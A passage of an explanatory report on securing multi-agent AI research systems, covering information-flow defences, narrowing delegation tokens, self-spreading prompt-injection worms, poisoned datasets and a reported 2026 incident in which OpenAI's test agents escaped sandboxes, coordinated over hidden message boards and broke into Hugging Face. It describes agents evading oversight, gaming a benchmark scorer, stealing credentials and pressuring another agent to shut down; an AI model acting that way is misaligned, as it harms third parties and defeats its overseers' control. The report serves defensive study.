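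However, the group's normal work follows the same kind of path as the attack. The literature agent's notes come from the web, the analysis agent bases its proposals on them, and the instrument agent runs the proposals, so the rule would stop every batch. The group could add a more specific rule that allows method 7 on tray 3, but that would also allow the extra runs. Instead of denying the call, a rule can trigger a prompt to the user, but this brings back the problem of tired reviewers. SEAgent's prompt lets the user make a permanent exception for the pattern.

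SEAgent's rules also miss the pooling case. The path from the measurements through both agents to the web search contains no untrusted source and ends in a read-only tool, so no rule matches and SEAgent allows the search. The group would have to write its own rule against sending measurements to external tools.

### SEAgent's results

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, which runs each tool in a separate compartment. They tested attacks with AgentDojo and InjecAgent, a benchmark of hostile tool results that they extended with hostile database entries, and ordinary work with API-Bank, which has 214 tasks and 52 tools. The ranges in the table cover different types of attack or different numbers of tools per task.

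| Measure | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Attack success rate, InjecAgent, hostile tool results | 7–46% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success rate, InjecAgent, hostile database reaching the planner | 50–80% | 43–55% | 0% |
| False positive rate, API-Bank | – | 5–18% | 0–5% |
| Correct tool calls, API-Bank | 63–79% | 37–54% | 68–75% |
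| Time per task, API-Bank | 10–16 s | 22–64 s | 9–13 s |

IsolateGPT did badly on hostile database entries because its compartments separate the tools but do not protect the planner, which reads those entries.

SEAgent produced only two false positives. In both, an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to save a health record or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so the change would remove a warning that the labels were meant to give. The same question of whether to trust a source would arise for every preprint site a literature agent uses.

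The 0% attack success rate depends on correct labels and on rules that fit the attacks. A language model wrote the labels and people corrected them. The data-theft attacks in InjecAgent all send the stolen data by email, which one of the four rules covers. Blocking theft through another channel would require another rule.

The evidence is thinnest for attacks between agents. The researchers found no large benchmark for these attacks, so they tested SEAgent on only one, the smart-lock attack, which it blocked. They did not run experiments with malicious users and relied instead on SEAgent's separation of each user's history.

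SEAgent clears the agents' memory after each request and has a model select which earlier entries to restore, along with their links in the graph. The researchers compared its token use, which measures how much text the model processes and therefore affects cost, only with that of undefended systems. On short API-Bank conversations, SEAgent used about a third more tokens, and the average share of correct calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3%. On longer multi-agent tasks involving travel and mortgages, it used 32% and 39% fewer tokens, and the agents achieved more of their goals. But the researchers had switched off the security rules for those tasks, so the gains come from the memory component and don't show how often the rules would obstruct a team of agents.

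### Testing SEAgent's assumptions

The definition requires someone to know T_q, which hardly anyone in research does. A chemist who asks for a better catalyst can't list in advance which papers the literature agent should read or how many measurements will be needed. Investigators can use the definition after an incident, when they know what the agents did and can ask whether the task needed it. Software that blocks actions beforehand needs a substitute, such as SEAgent's paths or the task rules that a model writes in Progent.

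Ji and colleagues also assume that agents escalate only when hostile outside input prompts them. The 2026 breach in OpenAI's research environment contradicts this. Earlier, milder incidents were also evidence against it, such as one in which an Anthropic agent met a login error and searched for other credentials. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by two of the agency's identity specialists, warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a vulnerability or pick up a forgotten credential.

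SEAgent's rules depend on this assumption because they check for an untrusted source. If the analysis agent finds the administrator's password in a local log and uses it, the path runs from the user through a trusted agent to a trusted tool, so no rule matches and the call goes ahead.

The third weak assumption is that tools come from a trusted supplier, which leaves out attacks like those in MCPTox.

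The graph can also lose track of a source because SEAgent resets it after each request. If the literature agent saved notes from the web yesterday and the analysis agent reads them today with a local file tool, the path in the new graph doesn't start on the web.

### Passing on less authority

Blocking suspicious paths leaves each agent's standing access in place. A second approach applies least privilege to each subtask, so that an agent has only the access the subtask needs. This is difficult when agents delegate to other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how limits get lost when an orchestrator summarises the user's task and passes part of the summary to a sub-agent, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user.

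The safe rule is that a sub-agent's rights are at most the intersection of its parent's rights and the subtask's needs:

rights(child) ⊆ rights(parent) ∩ needs(subtask)

A child agent's rights should also expire no later than its parent's. No agent then has a right that the person at the top of the chain did not grant, however long the chain is. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) adds that a child inherits all its parent's prohibitions and may receive more. As with any policy, software outside the model has to calculate the resulting rights and prohibitions.

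*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies such a rule when one agent delegates to another. In its example, an orchestrator may send text to the user and to internal services. The orchestrator requests a sub-agent to format a summary, along with permission for it to send data to an outside address. The system refuses the request before the sub-agent's model runs.

An agent that can do a job may still be bad at judging which other agents to trust with it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) therefore proposes separate permissions for delegating, with an outside verifier to approve some transfers.

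### A credential that can only be narrowed

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a credential that builds in the intersection rule. The credential is a signed list of tools and permitted argument values. Its holder can create a copy for another agent with equal or narrower rights, but not one with broader rights.

Suppose the chemistry group adds a coordinating agent that assigns work to the other agents. At 9:00 a chemist approves a campaign, and the laboratory's credential server issues the coordinating agent a token that lasts until 18:00. The coordinating agent then asks the instrument agent to measure a batch on trays 3 and 5 by noon.

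| | Coordinating agent's token | Needs of the subtask | Instrument agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | search, run_method | run_method | run_method |
| Methods | 7, 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Trays | 3, 4 | 3, 5 | 3 |
| Samples per call | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Expiry | 18:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| Further delegations | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The instrument agent gets access only to tray 3, because {3, 4} ∩ {3, 5} = {3}. The coordinating agent never had access to tray 5, so it cannot pass that access on, even if the subtask requires it.

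When the instrument agent calls run_method, its harness sends both tokens with the request. An enforcement point in front of the instrument then makes four checks:

1. The credential server signed the coordinating agent's token.
2. The coordinating agent signed the instrument agent's token, which is no broader than its own and expires no later.
3. The instrument agent's private key signed this request, so a thief with only a copy of the token cannot use it.
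4. The method, tray and number of samples match the instrument agent's token.

If a hijacked coordinating agent wrote tray 5 into the second token, check 2 would fail and the instrument would not start. The enforcement point needs only the credential server's public key and makes no network calls. OAuth, the widely used standard for letting software act on a user's behalf, already lets an agent exchange a token for a narrower one, but the agent must contact a server each time.

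The tokens also help prevent the confused deputy problem. If the literature agent asks for 24 more runs, it has to supply a token that covers them, and its own token covers only searches. This is Hardy's remedy, in which each request includes the permission it needs. It works only if the harness matches each request to the right token. If the literature agent's message enters the instrument agent's prompt during the coordinating agent's task, the model may act on it and the harness may attach the coordinating agent's token. The damage is then limited to what that token allows, which is running method 7 on tray 3 until noon.

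### What narrowing does not cover

A token can limit the samples in one call but not the total over several calls. The coordinating agent could also give two agents tokens for 48 samples each. Neither token would be broader than the coordinating agent's own, but together the two agents could run 96 samples. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that delegation cannot increase authority under certain conditions. Every enforcement point must be able to evaluate the actual limits, and agents must draw on shared budgets through a single counter that reserves each amount before use.

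Revoking a token early is also difficult, because an enforcement point that works offline can't detect that the chemist cancelled the campaign five minutes ago. *AGENTCAP* (2026) deals with this by checking every token in the chain for revocation each time an agent uses it, so cancelling the coordinating agent's token also disables the instrument agent's. Short lifetimes are simpler, but they leave the token usable until it expires.

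Narrowing each agent's permissions does not prevent agents from pooling them either, because both agents may need the access they combine. Muruaga's system keeps a list of prohibited combinations, such as reading confidential files and sending messages outside, and checks each action against everything the agents have already done in the session. Muruaga proves that no listed combination can occur if the system checks actions one at a time, but the proof does not cover unlisted combinations.

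Muruaga tested the system without relying on the model to resist the attack, by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call. The success rate of data-theft attacks on AgentDojo fell from 75–100% to 0%. A further check, on whether each action fits the task the user declared at the start, reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and that of data-manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%. The share of tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings tested.

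Such restrictions could be more disruptive for research. The chemistry group could prohibit web searches after any agent has read unpublished measurements, but its work alternates between reading papers and reading measurements, so the rule would interrupt it. The group could get the work done by running the searches in a separate session, but Muruaga's system does not track combinations across sessions.

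### Standards for agent identity

All these controls work only if the enforcement point can identify which agent is calling and for whom. According to NIST, this isn't possible in many organisations, because people share their own passwords with agents or give them long-lived keys that work for anyone who has them. If an agent starts an instrument with a chemist's password, the log records that the chemist started it.

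In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which requested advice on applying existing identity standards to agents. One of its questions was how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, which is again the problem of the unknown T_q. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session about the planned demonstration project. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments but no practice guide so far.

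The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a draft with more specific proposals. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers from six companies including OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division, would give every agent a unique identifier and short-lived credentials. The language model must never have access to those credentials, because an injected instruction could make it reveal them. Tools should not forward the tokens they receive to other services. A user's click on "approve" does not count as authorisation until the authorisation server has issued a matching grant, so an agent's interface cannot give permission by itself.

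An IETF working group has adopted this draft and replaced it with its own version, according to Kasselman and colleagues' document page. Niyikiza's proposal is still an individual draft. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, would also require each agent's authority to be a subset of its delegator's, and would let the enforcement point verify this without contacting a server. None of these is a finished standard, so developers who build on them now may have to change their systems later.

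Kasselman and colleagues assume that a planning step turns the agent's mission into a list of permissions, but their draft doesn't cover that step. A token can prove that the chemist's server allowed method 7 on tray 3, but not that the experiment needed it. The group still has to judge whether the experiment needs the permitted actions when it approves a campaign. It can limit the harm from a mistake with existing tools, by replacing the instrument agent's permanent key with a new one for each campaign.

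## How one agent contaminates another

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions if another agent passes it bad material. Cross-agent contamination is the spread of instructions, false data, goals or credentials from one agent to another that should not have received or trusted them. A password contaminates an agent as soon as it arrives, because the agent can then use it, but an instruction or a false measurement does so only if the agent acts on it, stores it or passes it on.

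Contamination can lead to privilege escalation, as with the literature agent's request for 24 extra runs. It can also do damage without misuse of access, for example if the analysis agent fits its model to an invented measurement.

### What spreads and how it travels

| What spreads | Case in the chemistry group | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The literature agent copies hidden text from a web page into its notes, and the analysis agent obeys it | Shared files |
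| False data | The literature agent stores a fabricated reaction yield, and the analysis agent uses it | Shared memory or a dataset |
| Goals | The analysis agent tells the instrument agent to keep the machine busy, and the instrument agent adopts this as its aim | Messages |
| Credentials | The analysis agent prints its cluster password in a log that the other agents read | A common service |

A password can also travel in a message, and an instruction in a log. The route determines how far the material can go. A message reaches only the agents in the conversation. An entry in shared memory reaches every agent that later reads it, even after the group has shut down the agent that wrote it. A public dataset can reach agents at other institutions. Services that agents share include job queues, logs and message boards, such as the message board agents used in the 2026 breach that began in OpenAI's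 research environment.

### Common mistakes and authorised collaboration

Two agents can share a false belief because they used the same bad source, without either contaminating the other. For example, literature agents at two universities might each download the same fabricated dataset. One way to tell is to ask whether the second agent would have made the mistake without hearing from the first. Separating the agents would stop contamination, but it wouldn't prevent errors from a source they both use.

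*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a case in which two agents made the same mistake and then reinforced it. In February 2026, 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. One researcher emailed two of the agents, Doug and Mira, pretending to be their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's account on Discord, a chat service. Both agents rightly rejected the email. But they checked by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine, and an impostor would also have said yes. They then praised each other's judgement in a shared channel, which made them more confident without giving them any new evidence.

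The same two agents also collaborated with permission when a researcher prompted Doug to teach Mira how to download scientific papers. Doug's first method failed on Mira's computer, so the agents compared their systems until they found a web address that worked. Mira followed another agent's instructions, as a contaminated agent would, but the people in charge had asked for this. A filter that blocked every instruction between agents would also have prevented this lesson.

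### Instructions that copy themselves

In 2024, researchers showed that hostile material can spread through a group of agents if it makes each agent pass it on. One demonstration, Agent Smith, used an altered image in a simulated population of agents that chatted in random pairs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the attack in *Cowpox*. In each round, half the agents chose an image from their albums and sent it to a partner, which saved it. The attackers had altered their image to trigger harmful output and to make the agents' search software rank it above the others. When Wu and colleagues ran the attack on 128 agents, it reached at least 93% of them within 32 rounds.

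Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, did something similar with text. They simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents, starting with one compromised agent in each. The hostile text reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after about five turns and all 50 in the largest after about 11. The spread depended on how the agents retrieved memories. Each agent retrieved only the three with the highest scores, which were based partly on a language model's rating of each memory's importance. The hostile text included a request for the highest rating, and the model gave it an average of 10. Without that request, the average fell to 1.94, and the infection died out after about three turns.

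Both experiments used simplified worlds and models that are now old. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. An OpenClaw agent keeps its standing instructions in text files that it can edit, and the harness loads them into the prompt at every start. If an attacker gets the agent to copy hostile text into these files, the text survives a restart. The researchers counted an infection as successful only if the text stayed in the files and the agent, after a restart, carried out the attacker's task and then passed the text on during ordinary conversation.

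In each of 2,250 trials, an infected agent tried up to three times to infect another. It could direct the other agent to a web page, recommend a skill for it to install or send the text directly.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
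| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most effective route, even on models that resisted the others. Repetition also helped. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted the text on the first attempt in 54% of trials and within three attempts in 78%, so one refusal is weak evidence that an agent will refuse again. In a separate test of 90 infected agents, the text was still in every agent's files after five restarts.

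The researchers also tested how far the infection spread along chains of up to five further agents. On average, it reached 4.8 of them through skills and 4.1 through web pages, since every agent received an exact copy of the instructions. It reached only 3.0 through direct messages, because each model reworded the text and the instructions became vaguer.

These rates probably overstate the danger to a well-run laboratory. None of the five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and recent Claude models almost never obeyed injected instructions in the tests Anthropic commissioned. The agents also ran with default settings and talked in a quiet channel, with no people who might have noticed an odd request.

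*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) showed that an infection can spread from one kind of agent software to another. Zha and Wang tested three open-source frameworks, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. The attack targeted the scheduled-task files that the software reads at regular intervals. After one hostile message, it infected a chain of three agents on each framework and another chain that spanned different frameworks, with no further human action. Zha and Wang report that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied 100% of the time, but they do not give the number of trials, so the study shows that such spread is possible but not how likely it is.

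They also tried removing an infected agent's permission to send messages, which stopped it from passing on the hostile text but not from keeping it. Removing its permission to write files instead stopped it from keeping the text but not from passing it on. Only removing both permissions stopped both effects, and few research agents could do their jobs without either.

### False data contains no instructions

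Defences against prompt injection look for text meant to direct the agent. A fabricated measurement contains no such text, so it can get past them. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested whether false data could mislead AI research systems that honest scientists use.

The researchers took real public data on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of driverless cars. They altered the numbers or added invented ones, wrote misleading descriptions, and put the altered datasets on four data-sharing sites, in private folders that only their test agents could find. A team member who had not altered the data wrote the research questions, none of which mentioned a dataset. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI then researched the questions in 450 runs.

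The agents retrieved the false data in 84% of runs. In 49.6% of all runs, they stated the false conclusion in their final report without a caveat. The rate was 62.0% with Gemini CLI, 55.3% with Claude Code and 31.3% with Codex. The agents flagged the manipulation in 6% of runs. Data that contradicted the true finding worked as well as data that exaggerated it, which suggests that an attacker could choose the conclusion. Sometimes an agent found both the original dataset and the false one, criticised the methods behind the original and accepted the false one.

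Asking the agents for a more critical analysis made the attack less successful by changing which datasets they retrieved, but it did not help them notice the manipulation. An agent with a careful prompt may therefore avoid bad data mostly by luck.

Gyevnár and colleagues used a single agent in each run, so they measured how false data enters a research system, not how it passes between agents. In the chemistry group, the false result would spread if the literature agent wrote it in its notes and the analysis agent used it. Publishing the result could spread it further, because other agents might treat the group's paper as independent confirmation of the fake.

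*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one agent's invented results could get past other agents. An agent running on GPT-5 wrote machine learning papers with invented results, and three older OpenAI models reviewed them. The researchers set the reviewers' acceptance thresholds using 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a conference that accepted about 32% of its submissions. Fake papers that claimed spectacular improvements were the most successful, with 67% passing the stricter threshold and 82% passing the looser one.

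In 39.5% of the papers that claimed spectacular improvements, at least one reviewer raised a concern about integrity, but reviewers often gave a passing score to a paper they had just questioned. Jiang and colleagues then added an explicit check for fabrication and tried it on 50 real and 50 fake papers. The share of papers with a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptances at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. When the models classified papers as genuine or fabricated, their accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

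Newer models may do better, and these reviewers could not run code or inspect data. But the experiment is evidence against using an agent that only reads a report to decide whether other agents can trust that report. It also suggests that a warning should automatically block a paper until someone resolves it, instead of leaving the reviewing model to weigh the warning against good presentation.

### What spread among six live agents

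The six agents in *Agents of Chaos* had email accounts, lasting memory and access to Discord, and each ran on its own virtual machine. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. All six ran on OpenClaw. The researchers gave them unrestricted command access and did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people message an agent.

In the clearest case of contamination, a researcher with no authority over an agent called Ash got it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could edit the document at any time. The researcher later added special days on which Ash had to behave in certain ways. Ash refused about half the time at first, but it complied in every case once the researcher reworded the instructions. It sent another agent, Flux, manipulative emails intended to make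 Flux shut down, and it removed people from the server.

Without prompting, Ash also sent the link to a third agent, Jarvis, and explained the document. Shapira and colleagues report this transfer but no harmful action by Jarvis. It is still a serious kind of contamination, because the attacker can change the document's rules or add a new goal after the recipient has checked it. An agent should therefore store a fixed copy of any document it intends to rely on, and someone should review later changes.

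False information also spread in a test after the main two weeks. A researcher impersonating Ash's owner told it that a fictional person was planning violence and asked it to warn everyone. Ash emailed all its contacts, and within minutes several people asked the researcher about the message.

The agents resisted more direct attempts. When a researcher asked an agent to post a fake system update with concealed instructions for other agents, it decoded the instructions and refused. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image.

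In one case, Doug noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request for file access to both it and Mira, and it warned Mira, which had complied. Mira replied that it would refuse in future. But the researchers found no record of this decision in Mira's memory, so it may have lasted only as long as the conversation. Ash's link to the hostile document, by contrast, was in its permanent memory.

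Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses and not to measure how common they are, so their cases provide no failure rates.

### When contamination grows and when it dies out

How far contamination spreads depends on how many others each contaminated agent goes on to contaminate. Epidemiologists call the average the reproduction number, R. In a simple model,

R = c × p × (1 − g)

where c is the number of agents that each contaminated agent reaches, p is the share of them that would accept the material, and g is the share of transfers that a gate blocks. If R is above 1, each step produces more new cases than the last. If R is below 1, the spread dies out. The numbers in this table are invented.

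| | No gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached (c) | 5 | 5 |
| Share that accept (p) | 30% | 30% |
| Transfers blocked (g) | 0% | 60% |
| Reproduction number (R) | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Average new cases at the fifth step | 7.6 | 0.08 |

With the gate, an outbreak contaminates 2.5 agents on average, including the first. To bring R below 1, the gate has to block more than 1 − 1/(c × p) of transfers, which is one third in this example. Zhang and colleagues also assume five contacts per agent, and their measured infection rates give an R ranging from 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 to 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5. A gate would then have to block more than 50% of transfers for Kimi-K2.5 and more than 76% for Minimax-M2.5.

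R is only an average. If each agent in the invented example accepts or rejects the material independently, about 32% of outbreaks would die out by chance even without a gate. With the gate, the first agent would still contaminate at least one other 47% of the time. The 47% figure matters more for a small team like the chemistry group. Contamination cannot spread far among its three agents, but a single contaminated instrument agent can ruin a batch of samples.

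The model also treats every agent as equally connected, but an orchestrator may exchange messages with every agent in a system, and one entry in shared memory can reach all its readers at once. Acceptance isn't constant either, since it rose with repeated attempts in *AgentWorm* and fell as language models reworded the text. The gate also may not block each transfer independently. An attacker who finds wording that passes it once can use the same wording everywhere, so g falls to zero for that attack.

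Finally, the simple model leaves out recovery. The equation for Agent Smith, as Wu and colleagues present it, includes it:

dr/dt = βr(1 − r)/2 − γr

Here r is the share of agents that are infected, t is time in rounds, β is the chance that an infected sender infects its partner, and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a round. The first term has a 2 because only half the agents send an image in each round. If β is greater than 2γ, the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With invented values of β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, it would settle at 75%. If β is less than 2γ, the infection disappears.

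Zhang and colleagues used a similar model to project the spread among 40,000 agents. Cleaning 5% of infected agents in each cycle left 95–97% of the population infected, depending on the model. Even cleaning half of them in each cycle left 37–58% infected, because cleaned agents were reinfected. These projections rely on assumed contacts between agents, but they suggest that cleaning infected agents is not enough without also blocking the route of infection.

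### Marking text that another agent wrote

Lee and Tiwari put the sender's name in front of each agent's output so that the next agent could tell that output apart from the user's request. This label alone reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. Combining it with an instruction never to modify the user's request lowered the rate to 3%, and combining it with a special symbol that distinguished agents' text from the user's stopped every attack.

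The symbol alone also stopped every attack at first. The researchers then devised a way around it, and 76% of attacks succeeded. They wrote all their attacks by hand and warn that software could generate stronger ones, so the good results for the combinations may not last either.

*AgentWorm* includes a similar test on four of its five models. Instructions to be cautious and to treat messages from others as data lowered the attack success rate from 65% to 53%. Adding a ban on changing the agent's own instruction files lowered it to 37%. Both the ban and the hostile text were in files the agent trusted, and the model often followed the hostile text. A mark is more dependable if software outside the model acts on it, as information flow control is meant to ensure.

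### Gates on shared memory

A memory gate checks each entry before other agents can read it. In *Prompt Infection*, the model that rated each memory's importance followed instructions in the memory itself, so a similar model would make a poor gate. Zha and Wang's gate accepts only entries in a fixed format and rejects free text and anything that resembles an injected instruction. In the chemistry group, an entry might consist of a compound, a concentration, a yield and a source, so the gate would reject a sentence telling the analysis agent to send its data elsewhere.

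This gate was part of a larger defence that blocked every attack Zha and Wang had demonstrated on one of their frameworks. They say ordinary work continued but give no false positive rate. A fixed format also cannot stop false data, because an invented yield still fits the yield field.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested whether agents could guard against false data by auditing a dataset before using it. The agent checks whether papers cite the dataset, whether other people appear to use it, whether its numbers look statistically odd and whether it agrees with related data. The audit also reminds the agent that someone may have tampered with the dataset. With the audit, agents stated false conclusions without caveats in none of 150 runs, compared with 16.7% of runs when the researchers only told them to act as rigorous, critical scientists. The audited agents flagged the manipulation in 77% of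 runs but still used the false data in 40%. A warning in the final report comes too late to protect a shared memory, so the gate should hold back a suspicious dataset until a person has reviewed it.

The best warning signs were disagreement with other datasets and simple anomalies such as impossible values. An attacker who knew this could produce more plausible numbers. Citations and download counts are also easy to fake, and a new dataset from an honest laboratory may have neither.

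The strictest memory gate allows no lasting changes at all. OpenClaw has an optional sandbox that discards an agent's changes to its instruction files at the end of each session. With the sandbox on, none of the *AgentWorm* attacks succeeded. Blocking commands prevented the attacker's tasks from running, but agents still stored the hostile text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. Anyone who watched only for harmful commands would miss these compromised agents. The researchers found 50 configuration files on GitHub from active deployments or users' backups, and none had the sandbox turned on.

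The sandbox presumably discards useful changes to those files too. It also doesn't stop an agent from repeating hostile text in the same conversation where the agent read it. A laboratory could let agents propose lasting changes and have a person approve them, which would be manageable if such changes are rare.

### Quarantine and a cure that spreads

Quarantine cuts off an agent that may be contaminated before it reaches others, so speed matters most. Suppose, in another invented example, that a contaminated agent contacts one new agent a day for five days and 30% of them accept the material. Quarantine after three days lowers R from 1.5 to 0.9, but quarantine after four days lowers it only to 1.2. Quarantine requires a way to recognise contaminated agents in a running system, which tools such as INFA-Guard try to provide.

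Restarting a contaminated agent is not enough, as the 90 infected OpenClaw agents show. The operator also has to restore its memory and instruction files from a clean copy and find everything it wrote while contaminated. In the chemistry group, that would include notes, proposals and any measurements that resulted from them.

Cowpox is designed for systems in which the defender controls only a few of the agents. Each protected agent uses a model to check its own answers for harmful content. If an answer is harmful, the agent creates a harmless replacement for the image that caused it, which the agents' search software ranks even higher than the original. Other agents then choose the replacement and pass it on, so the cure spreads in the same way as the attack. In theory, the cure overcomes the attack if it converts infected agents faster than the attack converts cured ones.

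Wu and colleagues protected four of 128 simulated agents. Infections peaked at 55–78% of agents, depending on the attack, and fell to about 3% or less by round 50. But the attack reached roughly 90% of the agents at some point, so almost all of them could have done harm before they recovered. Protecting 16 agents lowered the peak to about 40%. A second attack, which the researchers built from the cure, infected fewer agents than the first.

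The Cowpox paper tested its cure only in the Agent Smith simulation, where agents pass on whichever image the search software ranks highest. Agents that exchange notes and measurements work differently. The cure also changes the memory of agents whose owners never agreed to it, which is uncomfortably close to contamination. A laboratory that controls all its agents can more simply delete the hostile entry from shared memory and restore every agent that read it.

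## The 2026 breach that began in OpenAI's research environment

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research environment escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. Many of the agents looked for ways to cheat instead and worked together, although OpenAI meant each one to work alone.

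OpenAI described the sequence of events in a technical report in August 2026. On the same day, two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a study of the agents' messages and reasoning. The study, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), focused on the week of the attack.

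### From a missing file to administrator access

The breach began in Artifactory, a service that stores copies of software packages so agents can install them without contacting the internet themselves. OpenAI ran its own Artifactory instance and gave many agents the same login.

On May 8, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them, failed, and accidentally left a file in the service. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not open. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this one and began adding their own. The shared login let them write to the service, so they did not have to exploit a flaw.

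By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, helped partly by information from the notes. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run used a different flaw to turn the shared login into administrator access. Until July 4, they ran their own code on the service and exchanged commands, results and credentials through the notes. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the run continued.

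The agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage late on July 4. Responders investigating the next day found an account and programs that agents had added. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a new copy, which cleared the notes. They also removed the shared login from new research work and blocked the route to administrator access. Security evaluations resumed on July 7.

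### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents reached the internet again within minutes of midnight UTC on July 8, and by that afternoon they were leaving messages in the new Artifactory. The main message board started at about 23:00, when an agent that had judged its task impossible looked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages.

The clean-up had removed a login and some flaws, but any agent with the minimal permissions needed to install packages could still leave text that the others could read. The agents were also quick to look for such a channel. OpenAI had trained the main model during the weeks when the first message board existed and later found that the training had rewarded improvised communication, which deleting the notes did not undo.

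On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next morning, agents used Hugging Face accounts to obtain internal data from the company's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. In total, they ran code in 41 of the processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials for other internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

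The attack died down partly by chance. At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended the agents' runs but don't know which one or why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its own systems. Responders linked this activity to the break-in on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two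 of those credentials.

The activity on July 19 came partly from agents using a different internal model. They found a signing key that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. An agent can therefore pass a credential to agents that start after it has stopped, so cleaning up requires finding everything the earlier agents stored.

### How many agents took part

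Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts and the contents of the main message board. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the board between July 8 and July 13. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

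The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced to it. Agents could also ask the others to hold off or veto a plan, but this did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead.

The two reports emphasise different motives. OpenAI describes agents that wanted to steal solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were more interested in how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. The agents already knew how to produce the correct secret strings without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any string obtained by cheating. This belief was behind much of the attack, but it was false. OpenAI's version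 of the test had no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the strings.

The figures for agents and messages are more reliable than the findings about motives. There was too much text for the researchers to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They caught several errors by these agents and could not rule out deception. OpenAI also set the dates for the investigation and could redact non-public information, although the researchers say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched questions METR had already published, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself contributed to the behaviour.

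### One login for many workloads

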